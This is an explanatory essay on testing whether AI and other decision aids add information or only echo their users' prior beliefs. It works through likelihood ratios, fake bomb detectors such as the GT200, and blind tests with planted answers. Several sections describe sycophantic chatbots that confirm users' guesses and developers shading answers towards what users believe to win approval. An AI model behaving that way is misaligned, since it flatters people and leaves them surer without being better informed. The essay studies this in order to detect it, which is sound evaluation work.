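# How to Tell Whether an AI Decision Aid Adds Information or Only Confirms What Its Users Already Believed

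## What it means for a decision aid to add information

A decision aid is a device, model or service that produces an output to inform a person's decision. Examples include a hand-held detector at a checkpoint, a risk score on a hospital ward and a chatbot that answers questions about tax. The user is the person who consults the aid and then decides, usually called the operator when the aid is a hand-held device. Most users already have some view of a case before they see the output, and that view is their prior belief.

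A decision aid's added information is how much its output reveals about the truth to someone who already knows what the user thinks. Some aids only ratify, which means they return the user's prior belief as if it were a separate finding, in a new form such as a swinging needle or a percentage on a screen. So an evaluator, who might work for a hospital, a police force or a regulator, has to ask how much information the aid adds, as well as whether it is accurate and whether its users like it.

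### Scoring outputs against the truth

Measuring whether an aid adds information requires an answer key, a record of what was true in each test case. In one common situation, checking whether the aid agrees with other judges cannot replace that key. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) studies AI agents that screen items for a human assessor, and assumes that the agents all represent an item the same way internally because they are built on similar models. It proves that, under this assumption, no statistic of the agents' outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, however many agents there are and however much data they produce. In its worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 papers at a hypothetical venue. The nominations alone are consistent with human experts accepting all 200 papers or none of them.

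When the correct answers are known, the basic measure of an output is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the output if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) tested 228 firearm examiners on pairs of fired cartridge cases whose sources the researchers knew, asking whether the same gun had fired both. Examiners could also call a comparison inconclusive, and they did so for 59 of the 911 same-gun pairs and 323 of the 900 different-gun pairs. Those counts give a likelihood ratio of about 0.18 for the claim that the same gun fired both, so even an "inconclusive" was evidence of about 5.5 to 1 that the guns were different.

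The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p). Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. If the claim was initially as likely as not, the new odds equal the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p).

Many models produce a score instead of a verdict, and their developers usually report an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It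 notes that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the model would then steer women at extreme risk away from the surgery they need. The paper holds that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful". The AUROC also takes no account of what the user already knew, so it can't show whether the model adds information.

The last term is blinding, which means keeping a fact from people whose knowledge of it might influence the result. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use. He blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique, and so exposed it as a sham. The guideline also warns that "double blind" has no settled meaning, since a survey of 200 trials with that label found 18 different combinations of people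 who had actually been blinded. Here, a double-blind test of a decision aid is one in which neither the person using the aid nor anyone in contact with that person knows the right answer.

### The criterion

Let Y be the truth about a case, H the user's judgement before seeing the output, and S the output. An aid that only ratifies satisfies

S ⟂ Y | H, which is the same as P(Y | H, S) = P(Y | H).

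The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". To test for this independence, the evaluator groups the cases in which the user thought the same thing and checks whether the output is related to the truth within each group. If it isn't, every output has a likelihood ratio of 1 within that group, and the user learns nothing from it.

The same aid can add information for one user and not for another. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that summarises an X-ray, which may help a non-expert a good deal but hardly help an expert who is already looking at the same X-ray. The paper concludes that benchmarking an AI system on its own can be misleading, because the system can raise its score by getting better at things its user already knew.

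A coin toss also satisfies the equation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise note that a low value of a related measure can mean either that a signal is uninformative or that the decision-maker has already used the information in it. An output counts as ratification only if it adds nothing and also follows H.

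An evaluator who records H only as a yes or no can mistake the user's own confidence for information added by the aid. Suppose a user is right 95% of the time when she feels sure and 65% of the time when she hesitates, and the two kinds of case are equally common, so she is right 80% of the time overall. An aid that only reproduces her degree of confidence will separate the 95% cases from the 65% cases. It will look informative to the evaluator, even though all of the information came from her. Asking her for a probability before she sees the output avoids this mistake.

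### Two aids with the same accuracy

Suppose that positive and negative cases are equally common and that the user is right in 80% of cases of each kind. Aid A repeats the user's view in 95% of cases and reverses it in the other 5%, chosen at random. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. Aid B assesses the evidence separately. It is also right in 77% of cases of each kind, and its errors are independent of the user's.

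These two aids perform identically on any test that ignores the user's judgement. Each has an accuracy of 77%, an AUROC of 0.77 (counting ties as half) and a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, for a positive output. The difference appears only when each aid's output is cross-tabulated with the user's judgement.

| Per 1,000 cases | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| User right, aid agrees | 760 | 616 |
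| User wrong, aid agrees | 190 | 46 |
| User right, aid disagrees | 40 | 184 |
| User wrong, aid disagrees | 10 | 154 |
| Aid right in total | 770 | 770 |
| Chance the user is right when the aid agrees | 760/950 = 80% | 616/662 = 93% |
| Chance the user is right when the aid disagrees | 40/50 = 80% | 184/338 = 54% |

A's output doesn't change the probability that the user's view is right, because A is as likely to repeat the user's judgement when it is wrong as when it is right. B's output raises that probability to 93% when it agrees with the user and lowers it to 54% when it disagrees. On the log-odds scale (with natural logarithms), the user's own judgement has a value of 1.39, and B adds or subtracts 1.21, giving 2.59 or 0.18, while A adds zero. Even when B disagrees, the user's view is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so its disagreement works more as a warning than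 as a correction. The value of that warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A can also do harm. Amin and colleagues model correlation neglect, a habit that experimenters have often observed, in which people treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence. A user who reads that A is 77% accurate and mistakes it for an independent second opinion will give its output the same weight as B's. In the 95% of cases where A agrees with her, she will believe she is 93% likely to be right, when the true figure is still 80%.

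A test of conditional independence can check for the difference directly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents one for the opposite question, whether a human expert adds anything to an algorithm. The test pairs cases with nearly identical inputs to the algorithm, swaps the expert's judgements within randomly chosen pairs, and checks whether the swapped judgements fit the outcomes as well as the real ones. If they fit worse, the expert was using information the algorithm lacked. Applied to emergency-room decisions about patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the test showed that physicians' decisions contained information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to the actions of college advisers.

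For a decision aid, we reverse the test by grouping cases according to the user's view and randomly shuffling the aid's outputs within each group. A's accuracy stays at 77% because its outputs were already unrelated to the truth within those groups, while B's falls to about 60%.

### Why agreement does not settle it

A agrees with the user in 95% of cases and B in 66% (0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23). High agreement does not show that an aid is only echoing its user, because a good aid will often agree with a good user. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree in 90.5% of cases. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, concludes that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

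Agreement is even higher when a condition is rare. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand. The physician and the AI system each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people, independently of each other. They agree about 98% of the time, more often than aid A agrees with its user, mostly because both correctly clear healthy people. Yet a person flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease when the other's result is unknown, and an 83.1% chance when both flag them.

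A better measure compares observed agreement with the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) uses such a statistic, κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), where agreement means being right together or wrong together. κ is zero for aid B and (0.95 − 0.662)/(1 − 0.662), or 0.85, for aid A. The paper also gives a formula for converting κ into the probability that one judge copies the other, which yields 0.9 for aid A. This is correct because repeating the user's answer in 95% of cases and reversing it in 5% is equivalent to copying it in 90% and tossing a fair coin in the rest.

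Even so, a high κ is only grounds for suspicion. Two readers working independently may misread the same blurred images, so their errors can coincide without any copying. The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. An aid can also share some of the user's blind spots and still meet the criterion, which is whether its output helps once H is fixed.

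Agreement becomes valuable when the two judgements are separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested a rule under which a person and an AI system judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, the rule beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI system advises and the person decides. In the example here, with a second user who is also right 80% of the time and errs independently, the rule would get 89% of cases right with aid B and 80% with aid A, the same as the first user alone.

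### How a belief reaches the output

The most physical way for users' beliefs to affect an aid's output is through the operator, who moves the device or interprets its reading. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, describes an experiment in which scent-dog handlers who wrongly believed that a site held a target scent reported more alerts there. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* notes that handlers may hurry past places they think are empty and linger where they expect a find, often without meaning to.

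Users may tell a language model what they already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that if a system draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world, a perfectly rational user who doesn't know this becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. They then asked people to discover a rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot behaved in its standard way, 5.9% of users found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it showed randomly chosen sequences that obeyed the rule.

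A decision aid can also learn its users' beliefs from its training data. A diagnostic model may learn from doctors' past decisions as well as from what turned out to be wrong with their patients. The risk score it gives a doctor may then reflect her own department's habits.

Finally, the developer may have trained the system to please. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate it with two questions about intermittent fasting, one hopeful and one sceptical. Both answers begin by telling the user she is right. One cause they cite from earlier research is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with the user. They also argue for a cause of their own. If users check surprising answers more often than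 expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best to shade some answers towards what the user believes.

Sycophancy and ratification overlap but are not the same. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the shaded answer still rises and falls with the system's own assessment, so a user who knew the amount of shading could undo it and recover that assessment in full. A sycophantic adviser can therefore add information, though a user who takes its answers at face value will get less of it.

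None of these routes requires anyone to lie. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, convinced some of the leading experts on animal behaviour. According to Beran, the horse answered correctly only when the person watching him knew the answer, because he was responding to small changes in posture and tension that his questioners did not know they were making. But some sellers of fake bomb detectors knew what they were selling. This difference matters to a court and to whoever has to decide whether a design is worth repairing. It does not change the tests, which measure only how S, H and Y are related. The only extra precaution is that the evaluator should keep the answer key out of the seller's reach, since a dishonest seller has a reason to learn the answers in advance.

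## Why satisfied users and past successes prove little

Fake bomb detectors had thousands of users, many of them satisfied. Guards and soldiers trusted their lives to a plastic handle with an antenna, and some kept using it after British courts had jailed the men who sold it. Most users seem to have been sincere, but their testimony was very weak evidence that the devices worked, for reasons that apply equally to an aid with real electronics or a language model inside.

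### How the devices were sold

The first of these devices was the Quadro Tracker, which a South Carolina company sold to American police departments and school districts from 1993 to 1996. Its inventor, a former used-car salesman, had been trying to find lost golf balls. The FBI obtained an injunction against it in 1996, but a jury acquitted three of the company's principals of fraud in January 1997. Near-copies then went on sale in Britain. James McCormick sold the ADE 651, Gary Bolton the GT200, and Samuel and Joan Tree the Alpha 6.

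The ADE 651 and GT200 each had an antenna that swivelled above a handgrip. Their sellers said that the operator's static electricity powered the device and that a card tuned it to a chosen substance. When a Cambridge laboratory examined an ADE 651 card for TNT, it found the kind of anti-theft tag that shops use.

The table gives prices and outcomes. The McCormick figures come from the judge's sentencing remarks in *R -v- James McCormick* (Hone, 2013). The Bolton figures come from the BBC's *Businessman Gary Bolton jailed over fake bomb detectors* and The Independent's *Businessman Gary Bolton jailed for seven years over fake bomb detectors*. The figures for the Trees come from The World's *These bomb detectors were proved phony years ago, yet they’re still used* (2016).

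| Device | Seller | Price each | Cost to make | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE 651 | McCormick | $2,500 to $30,000 | Under $50 | Ten years in prison, May 2013 |
| GT200 | Bolton | Up to £10,000 | Under £5 | Seven years in prison, August 2013 |
| Alpha 6 | Samuel and Joan Tree | Thousands of dollars | A few dollars | Guilty of fraud, 2014 |

McCormick sold more than 7,000 devices and admitted to sales of over $50 million. One composite invoice to Iraq came to more than $38 million, but Iraq's total spending is unclear. In the Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009), the Iraqi Interior Ministry's inspector-general reported one purchase of 800 devices for $32 million, or $40,000 each, and a larger one for $53 million. The Jordan Times' *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (2016) puts the total at nearly $60 million. Middlemen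 probably took some of the difference between these sums and McCormick's own prices. In 2012 an Iraqi court convicted the head of the ministry's bomb squad of taking a bribe from the manufacturers, but the case did not address whether the devices worked.

Bolton's best customers included Mexico and the Thai army. Mexico bought around 1,200 devices, according to Gulf Times' *Man jailed for fake bomb detectors*, and the Thai army paid 600 million baht. Thai courts later convicted the local distributor three times and sentenced him to a total of 27 years. Thai PBS World reported that, at the time of the third conviction, prosecutors had not charged any of the officials who approved the purchases.

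The British government acknowledged in 2011 that it had helped Bolton's company sell the GT200 between 2001 and 2004, with army engineers demonstrating devices at arms fairs. In January 2010 it banned exports of such detectors, but only to Iraq and Afghanistan. A jury convicted Bolton on charges covering conduct up to July 2012.

The criminal cases depended on what the sellers knew. McCormick's jury found that he knew the devices did not work, while Hone accepted that the soldiers who carried them "believed in them". Hone could not link the device to any particular death, but he was satisfied that it had given a false sense of security and in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. He imposed the maximum sentence on McCormick, who still insisted that his detectors worked.

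The wands stayed in use after the convictions. Iraq's prime minister did not order his forces to give them up until July 2016, after a bomb killed almost 300 people in Baghdad. The vehicle carrying the bomb would have passed at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of them probably using wands. Nearly two weeks after the bombing, some checkpoints in Baghdad and Basra still had them. The same month, The Jordan Times' *From Beirut to Baghdad, ‘useless’ bomb detectors guard against disaster* (2016) described similar devices in Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. Dawn's *Pakistan's bogus bomb-detectors in business despite global scandal* (2016) reported that Pakistan had by then made more than 15,000 of a new variant, although officials there admitted that they were effectively useless. In 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards unveiled a similar-looking device that they said could detect COVID-19.

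### Why operators saw them work

An antenna on a loose hinge, held almost level, will swing if the hand tilts very slightly, and the operator can tilt it without intending to or feeling it. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect, in which expecting or imagining something causes small muscle movements without any decision to move. It also explains how dowsing rods and Ouija board pointers move.

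Michael Faraday showed this effect in 1853, when séance-goers sincerely believed that tables were turning under their hands. He placed layers of card, held together with soft cement, between the hands and the table. Afterwards the upper layers had slid further than the lower ones, so the sitters had been pushing the table without realizing it, rather than following it. When he gave them a pointer that showed any sideways push, the table stopped turning.

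A guard with a detector wand walks up to a car that makes him uneasy, the antenna dips towards it, and he takes this as confirmation of his suspicion. In controlled tests, operators of such devices did well when they knew where the target was, but no better than chance when they didn't.

Checkpoint work gave operators little reason to doubt what they felt. Nearly every car is harmless, so a wand that never moves is right about nearly every car. Operators also make real finds. Suppose 20 of 10,000 cars carry hidden weapons, and a guard going only by the look of the driver would search 500 cars, including 10 of those 20. If he carries a wand that swings towards whatever he already suspects, his records will show 10 seizures and a weapon in 2% of the cars the wand pointed at, ten times the rate among all cars. He would have made the same seizures without the wand. Nobody will log the 10 cars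 he missed unless a bomb goes off.

The impressive totals that officials quoted could not show whether the devices worked. Iraq's interior minister said the ADE 651 had helped to detect or prevent more than 16,000 bombs. Thai officers credited the GT200 with success in 173 of 236 incidents, which they called a rate of more than 80%, though it is 73%. Judging the devices requires a comparison with what the same men would have found using their eyes and a dog, and neither figure provides one. In Iraq, the ADE 651 may well have made things worse even where the guards' instincts were good, because checkpoints normally used it instead of physically inspecting vehicles, as Bend Bulletin reported.

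### Excuses that no result could contradict

Failures might have corrected the impression, but defenders had an answer for most of them. They could treat a false alarm as a correct detection of something harmless. If a search turned up nothing, the police could blame perfume, air freshener or the driver's gold fillings, according to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Magic Bomb Wand Would Be Funny if It Didn’t Kill People*. McCormick said that fragrances contain traces of an explosive.

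Proponents blamed missed bombs on the operator. In Iraq they said he had to be rested, with a steady pulse and body temperature. In October 2009 a car bomb exploded in southern Thailand after a GT200 scan had cleared the car, and a deputy interior minister said the officer's nerves had raised his temperature and disrupted the device. An excuse like this requires no measurements, because the failure itself is taken as proof that the operator was unfit.

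Other defenders blamed causes further removed from the device. Nouri al-Maliki, whose government had bought Iraq's wands, said that the first batches worked and later deliveries were fakes, so any failure could be blamed on a bad batch. When American scientists found that the Mole, a forerunner of the GT200, did no better than chance, its makers and McCormick protested that the experiment had been mishandled. According to a magazine article excerpted by Longreads, the trial was double-blind, and the Mole had scored perfectly when its operator could see where the explosive was. Their complaint therefore dismissed the results that the operator could not have produced from his own knowledge. The Thai army said that failures came from units using the GT200 without the two other devices meant to accompany it. By that reasoning, no failure of the GT200 on its own would count against it, even though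 users could still give it part of the credit when all three devices were used.

A police captain in Iraq's Diyala province told Reuters that he knew the wand was useless and that it served as a scarecrow. His claim was about deterrence, which a test of detection can't settle. An Iraqi satirist pointed out, however, that the bombers had also heard that the wands were fake.

Likelihood ratios show how much evidence an excuse can remove. Suppose a working detector would miss a bomb 10% of the time, and a useless one that swings at random would miss it 95% of the time. One miss is then 9.5 to 1 evidence that the detector is useless, and two independent misses are about 90 to 1. But if a working detector also misses 95% of the time when its operator is nervous, and we infer from each miss that the operator was nervous, the ratio falls to 1 and no number of misses is evidence that the detector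 is useless.

None of these excuses is obviously absurd. Sniffer dogs get tired, and real instruments do react to the wrong chemicals. But nobody committed beforehand to what would excuse a miss. If the operator declares himself fit before the search, a miss counts against the device. If perfume sets off the antenna, hidden perfume should set it off too, and somebody can test that by hiding some.

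Some users did test the ADE 651 wand, and they were the dissatisfied ones. Police in Diyala hid a handgun and a grenade in one of their own vehicles and found that the wand did not detect them. UN peacekeepers in southern Lebanon bought four of the wands and soon dismissed them as "objects with no value". These trials were crude, but the people running them knew the right answer, and guards at checkpoints almost never did.

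### Counting one opinion twice

Correlation neglect can make an aid that only repeats its user's view seem very helpful. Suppose a user is 80% sure of her view and is right 80% of the time, so her odds are 4 to 1. Because the aid repeats her view, it is also right 80% of the time, and a salesman could truthfully quote that figure. If she treats the output as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 0.80/0.20, which raises them to 16 to 1 and her confidence to 94%, even though she has learned nothing.

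If she consults the same aid again and treats the second reading as independent too, she reaches 64 to 1, or 98.5%, though her chance of being right is still 80%. This gap matters whenever a decision depends on a confidence threshold. A hospital might operate only if the surgeon is at least 90% sure. A surgeon who started at 80% and treated the aid as independent would go ahead after one reading. In 100 such cases, she would expect about six mistakes but make about twenty.

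She would probably also recommend the aid to colleagues. It agreed with her and made her more confident, so it felt like useful advice. A satisfaction survey would measure that feeling but wouldn't reveal the twenty mistakes unless someone also compared her final confidence with how often she was right.

Organisations can make the same error with each other's decisions. In 2016 the security manager of a Beirut shopping centre told The World that he had heard the talk about the Alpha 6, but that his guards were using it because the army and the police still were. If the army and police had each tested it separately, their use of it would be decent evidence. If the police bought it because the army had, the two endorsements count as only one, and if the army never tested it, they may be no evidence at all.

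### When the examples come from the user's own guess

In the model by Batista and Griffiths, even perfect reasoners double count. Each user starts with some data and a set of hypotheses, each with a probability. She picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the real world, but the sycophantic one draws its example from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. She assumes the example came from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule.

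Suppose 1,000 users each give hypothesis A a probability of 80% and its rival B 20%, and 800 of them then name A to the chatbot while 200 name B. The chatbot has two kinds of example, x and y, and x turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is. Of the 800 users who named A, 640 see x and 160 see y. Of the 200 who named B, 40 see x and 160 see y.

Belief in A rises to 94% among the 680 users who saw x, by the same arithmetic as in the double-counting case, and falls to 50% among the 320 who saw y. The average over all 1,000 users is (680 × 0.941 + 320 × 0.5)/1,000, or 80%, which is where it started. This calculation is the same whether A or B is true. If the examples had come from the world and B were true, only 200 users would have seen x, and average belief in A would have fallen to 59%.

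The general proof follows the same steps. In Bayes' rule, the user divides by the overall probability she gives to the example she sees. That probability is also exactly how often the example appears, because the chatbot samples from hypotheses that users chose in proportion to their own beliefs. The two terms cancel, so the average belief doesn't change after one example or, by repetition, after any number of them. But each user keeps receiving examples that suit her hypothesis and grows surer of it, so in the end about 800 of the 1,000 would be certain of A and 200 certain of B, whichever was true.

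Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people online with their number-sequence puzzle, based on a classic psychology experiment. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Many people naturally guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so people can't learn from it that their guess is wrong.

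| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Told to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Told to confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be warmly agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The confidence column is more useful for anyone thinking of judging an aid by its users' reactions. The group that did best lost nearly 57 points of confidence, while the group that did worst gained five. Even among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot gained 10.5 points.

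The experiment has limits. It used an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. The rule was also broader than the guesses people tend to make, which is when confirming examples help least. Every participant had a chatbot, so the results can't show that the default one left people worse off than thinking alone. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting chatbots found no statistically significant difference in participants' success at finding the rule (p = 0.143), and the striking contrast between the default and random chatbots was exploratory.

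Drop-out was uneven too. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because being refuted is unpleasant. This probably doesn't overturn the main findings. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and all of them had failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%. Even if everyone who gave no final rating had gained the full 100 points, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by more than 30 points.

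### Why agreement pays

The evidence so far suggests that users prefer advisers that leave them surer but no wiser. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. They also cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. A developer who trains on user ratings or tracks subscription renewals will therefore reward agreement, even without intending to.

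Economists had described the problem in human organisations long before. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) considers a manager who pays a subordinate to investigate something. The manager can't observe the truth directly, so she judges his work by comparing it with her own impression. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to report what he found, since that is his best guess at what she will have seen. If he has some idea of her opinion, he does better to shade his report towards it. She knows he is doing this, but she can't fully separate his findings from his guess about her views. She can get more honest reports by tying his pay less closely to agreement, but that gives him less reason to work hard.

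A simplified case shows how strong the temptation to agree can be. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time, an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of cases (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10). An adviser who echoes the user always agrees and is right in 80% of cases. Suppose also that the user rewards correct advice when he learns the truth, and rewards agreement equally when he doesn't. The honest adviser then gets more reward than the echoing one only if the user learns the truth in over 72% of cases, even though the honest adviser makes half as many errors. At a checkpoint, the guard waves most cars through unsearched, so he learns the truth far less often.

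## Blind tests with planted answers

An evaluator who plants the answers herself can rule out most of these excuses, because she knows what there was to find and can get the operator to agree beforehand that the conditions are fair. In 2011 a Mexican judge ordered such a test of the GT200 in a drug case in which the army had used the device. The army had earlier turned down an offer of a scientific test, citing its purchase contract.

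### The GT200 in a ballroom

Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013, *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*) ran the test in an abandoned ballroom, 90 metres by 20. They used the items that a GT200 had supposedly detected from outside the defendant's house: more than 1,600 capsules of a stimulant and four bullets. Two army officers trained on the device took part.

The officers first inspected the room and raised objections. One worried that sick neighbours might be taking medicine that would confuse the detector. He asked the experimenters to remove a table with coffee and soft drinks, and he complained that the envelope holding the drugs smelled of marijuana, so they sealed everything in a clean plastic bag. Both officers then signed a statement that the conditions did not hinder the GT200 and that it should be able to detect the sample. If they had refused, the test would have ended there,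 and the recorded result would have been that the device could not find the sample under those conditions.

In the next round, which was open, one officer put the sample in one of eight identical cardboard boxes while everyone watched, and the other searched for it with the GT200. He found it in all four searches, taking four to seven minutes each time. The experimenters had planned eight searches, but he said that he was exhausted and that the device stops working when its operator is tired, so they moved on to the blind round.

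Now the officers worked in separate teams, each with one experimenter. The hiding team labelled the eight boxes at random, then tossed a coin three times to choose one with equal probability. Its officer put the sample in that box and closed all the lids, and the team left by the main door. The searching team then came in from a waiting room by a side door, so the two teams never met. Its officer searched with the GT200 and marked the box he had picked without opening it. After the searching team left, the hiding team came back and recorded his choice. The officers later swapped roles. In 20 trials over one day, they found the sample three times.

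A guess is right one time in eight, so guessing should average 2.5 hits in 20 trials. The probability of exactly m hits is C(20, m) × (1/8)^m × (7/8)^(20−m), where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose which m trials are the hits. That gives 6.9% for no hits, 19.8% for one and 26.8% for two. Guessing would produce three or more hits in the remaining 46% of tests, so the GT200's score was ordinary for a device that does nothing. After each search, the experimenters also had the searching officer pick a box by tossing a coin three times, and this method found the sample once.

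Twenty trials were enough because the claimed accuracy was so high. A device that is right 85% of the time would average 17 hits, and it would score three or fewer about seven times in a trillion tests. Three hits in 20 favors guessing over such a device by a likelihood ratio of about 33 billion to 1. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís chose 20 trials because the chance of a guessing device succeeding in more than half of them, or of an 85% device failing in more than half, is in each case less than 1 in 10,000.

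The test couldn't rule out a very weak detector. One that found the right box a quarter of the time, twice as often as guessing, would still score three or fewer in about 23% of tests. This hardly matters for a device whose maker said it could find picograms of a substance from kilometres away, but it matters a lot for an aid whose makers promise only a modest improvement.

### Whether the lapses matter

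The experimenters did not fully follow their protocol. After five blind searches, the operator again said he was worn out, so he switched roles with the officer who had been hiding the sample. They switched again after every fifth search. The new searcher had seen where the sample had been and which boxes his colleague had picked, so he knew the running score, which the experimenters had planned to keep from both men. The experimenters also skipped a planned scan for hidden transmitters.

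Neither lapse could have produced the result. Coin tosses decided each new hiding place, so knowing the earlier ones didn't help with the next. A secret signal between the officers would have raised the score, which was at the level of guessing. The leak might have discouraged the officers, but the first five searches, before any swap, were all misses. A device that was right 85% of the time would miss all five in about one of every 13,000 sets of five searches.

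The officers raised new objections as the misses increased. One said that climbing the stairs from the waiting room left him agitated. The other said that the manual also called for a dog or a search by hand, and that the device was often picking the box next to the right one. But the manual gave an error of only two metres, and the officers themselves had set the boxes about six metres apart. The GT200 had also "worked" with the same room, bags and boxes in the open round earlier that day, which undercut most complaints about them.

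### The gap between the open and blind scores

Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, had used much the same design 13 years earlier. Its *Double-blind evaluation of the DKL LifeGuard Model 2* (1998) tested a box on a swinging handle that its maker sold as a detector of living people. A senior manager from the company operated it. One person hid in one of five large crates set 30 feet apart, chosen by a sealed random schedule. The manager found the right crate 10 times out of 10 when he had watched the person climb in. When neither he nor the investigators knew where the person was, he took much longer over each scan and found the right crate six times out of 25. According to Sandia, he blamed the crates' sharp edges, although the company had written that the device had "no known countermeasures".

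Testers evaluated the Mole, the GT200's forerunner, in the same way in Denver in 2002, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Product Alert MOLE Programmable Detection System*. The target was about 20 grams of C4 explosive in a film canister. *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports six correct choices out of 20, when guessing would give about five. The testers also used a spectrometer to check the outside of the test materials for stray explosive that could have affected the results, and found none.

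| Device | Operator knew the place | Operator did not know | Expected from guessing | How often guessing does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT200 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 | 46% |
| DKL LifeGuard | 10 of 10 | 6 of 25 | 5 | 38% |
| Mole | Perfect | 6 of 20 | About 5 | 38% |

A seller can still defend a device when only one of the two scores is known. A good detector would also get a perfect open score, which is why demonstrations persuade buyers. Skeptic's *The “High-Tech” Dowsing Stick Meets the Irresistible Challenge* (1996) reports that Interquest, a company that trains contraband dogs, endorsed the Quadro Tracker, then disowned it after concluding that the seller had staged the whole training session. A poor blind score, on the other hand, might come from a difficult room or a faulty unit.

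The open and blind scores together are much harder to explain away. The device, the room and the target stayed the same, but the score fell sharply when the operator no longer knew the answer. If knowing the answer made no difference, the GT200's seven hits would have been spread at random over its 24 trials, and they would have included all four open trials about once in 300 times. For the LifeGuard, the figure is about once in 23,000.

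One weakness of the comparison is that the open rounds came first, so a defender can blame the later failures on fatigue. Mixing open and blind trials in random order, or adding a second open round at the end of the day, would test that explanation. If the operator still found the box when he had seen it filled but failed in the blind trials, fatigue would not explain the difference.

### When the operator believes something false

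In an open trial, the operator's belief matches the truth, so a hit could come from either. In a third kind of trial, the evaluator leads the operator to believe that the sample is in one box when it is in another, then sees which box the device points to.

| Arm of the test | What the operator believes | An aid that reads the evidence | An aid that only ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The truth | Usually right | Right |
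| Blind | Nothing in particular | Usually right | At chance |
| Misled | Something false | Usually right | Wrong, in the direction of the belief |

The misled arm was unnecessary for the wands, because their blind scores were already at chance, but it is needed when an aid has some real ability. Suppose an aid follows the operator's belief in a share e of cases and uses the evidence in the rest, where it is right with probability a. It scores e + (1 − e)a in the open arm and (1 − e)a in the misled arm, a difference of e. In the blind arm it has no belief to follow, so it scores a. If e is 20% and a is 87.5%, the scores are 90% open, 87.5% blind and 70% misled. An evaluator who ran only the open and blind arms would see a gap of 2.5 points and probably ignore it, although the aid is repeating its operator's belief in one case out of five.

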